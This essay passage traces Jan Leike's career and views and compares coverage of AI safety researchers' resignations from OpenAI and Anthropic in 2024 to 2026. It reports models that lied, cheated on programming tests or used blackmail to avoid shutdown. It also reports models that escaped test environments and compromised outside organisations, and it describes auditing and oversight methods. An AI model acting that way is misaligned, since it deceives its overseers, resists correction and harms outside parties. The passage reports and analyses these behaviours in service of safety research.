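Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*, reported 6.1 million views for Leike's post, about one million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours and more than 100 million for Coxon's within days. Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI to research the article and that an editor had checked the facts. Coxon's total was still rising, and Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, put it at 159 million on 10 September, about 26 times Leike's. These figures count how often X displayed a post, and one person can account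 for several views, so they do not support the Associated Press's statement that Coxon had reached 100 million "people".

Lichtenberg called Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's and argued that the audience had changed more than the argument. In May 2024 much of the public saw the events at OpenAI as an internal corporate drama. By September 2026 most Americans opposed a data centre being built near them, politicians of both parties were worried about AI, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. He added that a post can also spread because many people have already shared it, so its reach is not evidence of whether it is right.

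Lichtenberg's account of the audience is persuasive, but the posts differed in substance. Leike had criticised one company's priorities and asked his colleagues to stay and change them. Coxon criticised the race itself, named two companies and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People who read Leike's thread as a story about a company were more or less right. Lichtenberg also listed Sutskever's exit among the safety-motivated ones, although Sutskever had publicly endorsed OpenAI's leadership as he left.

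The table covers seven reports on departures from August 2024 to October 2026.

| Report | Departure | Leike's words | What he illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | OpenAI's AGI safety staff, 2024 | "taken a backseat to shiny products" | The start of an exodus |
| Obsolete | Candela, 2025 | The full sentence on "safety culture and processes" | Turnover among safety leaders |
| Lichtenberg | Coxon, 2026 | The full sentence | An earlier warning with a smaller audience |
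| Nolan | Coxon, 2026 | None; does not name him | |
| Axios | Coxon, 2026 | None; does not name him | |
| Fortune (AP report) | Coxon, 2026 | None; does not name him | |
| Constantin | Robinson, 2026 | None; does not name him | |

The three reports that name Leike look back over a series of departures. The other four are news stories about one person, and three of them, by Nolan, Axios and the Associated Press, mention earlier resignations only in general terms. None of the three that quote him mentions that he had joined Anthropic. This hardly matters in an article about Candela, but it is a serious omission in Lichtenberg's, because Coxon was resigning from Anthropic.

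### Was Anthropic the more careful company?

Three Anthropic safety researchers agreed with Coxon that day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

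Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that Hubinger had issued similar warnings for years. In November 2025 Hubinger, posting as evhub, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document. He considered current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. He thanked Leike, among others, for discussing the essay with him.

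Leike and Hubinger both said that their company was not on course, but for different reasons. Leike complained in his 2024 thread that OpenAI gave safety too little attention and too few resources. Hubinger wrote in his reply that nobody at Anthropic yet knew how to solve the problem, however hard they tried. A company can have an excellent safety culture and still lack a solution, so Hubinger's post doesn't show that Leike was wrong to prefer Anthropic. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, also thought that Anthropic's staff took the danger more seriously.

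Other evidence about Anthropic's culture is less favorable. Sharma complained about pressure on the safety team. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported in early 2026 that Anthropic had removed a core safety commitment. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who had doubted the Superalignment plan in 2023, described the company's safety culture in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)".

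Coxon's argument is harder for Leike to answer than any of these. If Anthropic races because it trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals, hiring careful people may strengthen its reason to race. Booth had written that Leike did not care which company won, but in Coxon's account many of Leike's colleagues cared a great deal. None of the reports on Coxon in the table quotes a response from Leike.

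### Leike's role and views in 2025 and 2026

The December 2025 MATS profile lists Leike as a co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In early 2026 Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* described him as leading the team and called Hubinger head of the alignment stress-testing team, a narrower title. By September reporters were calling Hubinger the alignment science lead. It is unclear from the press reports whether the two share the job or Hubinger has taken it over.

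Leike gave his fullest recent account of the research in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from early 2026. He wrote that he had become "pretty nervous" early in 2025, when AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and some of the resulting models lied, cheated on programming tests or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he later admitted "didn't age well", because the next models behaved much better.

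His main evidence came from automated auditing. An AI "auditor" receives a scenario, such as a shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to draw the model into bad behaviour. A second AI then scores the exchange. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025. Some of the fixes were simple. Extra training data and prompts reduced one kind of misbehaviour to "essentially 0" on Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Anthropic's best model of the time. By the measure Leike trusted most, the company he had left was building models about as well aligned as those of the company he had joined, although the scores are little evidence of either company's safety culture.

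Leike called the measure very imperfect, and a score near zero on one set of invented scenarios did not guarantee good behaviour in a different setting. In the summer of 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations.

He also wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what today's models produce. Once they cannot, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Scalable oversight is meant to help with this problem, and in 2024 he had singled it out for TIME as the area of progress. He reported that his team had spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, without making much progress, but that he had never been more optimistic about alignment.

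As in 2023, his optimism rested on automated alignment research, and he now thought a human-level automated researcher was close. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that reflects what the tools were worth, they raised a team's output by between a tenth and a third, far less than the hundredfold increase Leike had described to Filan.

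Leike did not think the trouble with fuzzy tasks had to delay automation, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas, including scalable oversight. In *Alignment is not solved*, he conceded that research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth doing, might become a bottleneck, since his team did not know how to evaluate it reliably. If it did, he suggested, models could try a large number of ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting results many times.

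One reader replied that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, with nobody independent to notice it. Repeating a result would catch chance errors, but not an error of judgement that every copy shares.

By September 2026, both of Leike's employers shared the idea behind his 2023 plan. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each hoping that more powerful models would work out how to make later ones safe. The danger Coxon described comes from the same ability, since a model that can do alignment research can probably also help build its successor. Leike acknowledged this, writing that AI had begun to improve itself and that people "might not have much time" to learn how to align a superintelligence.
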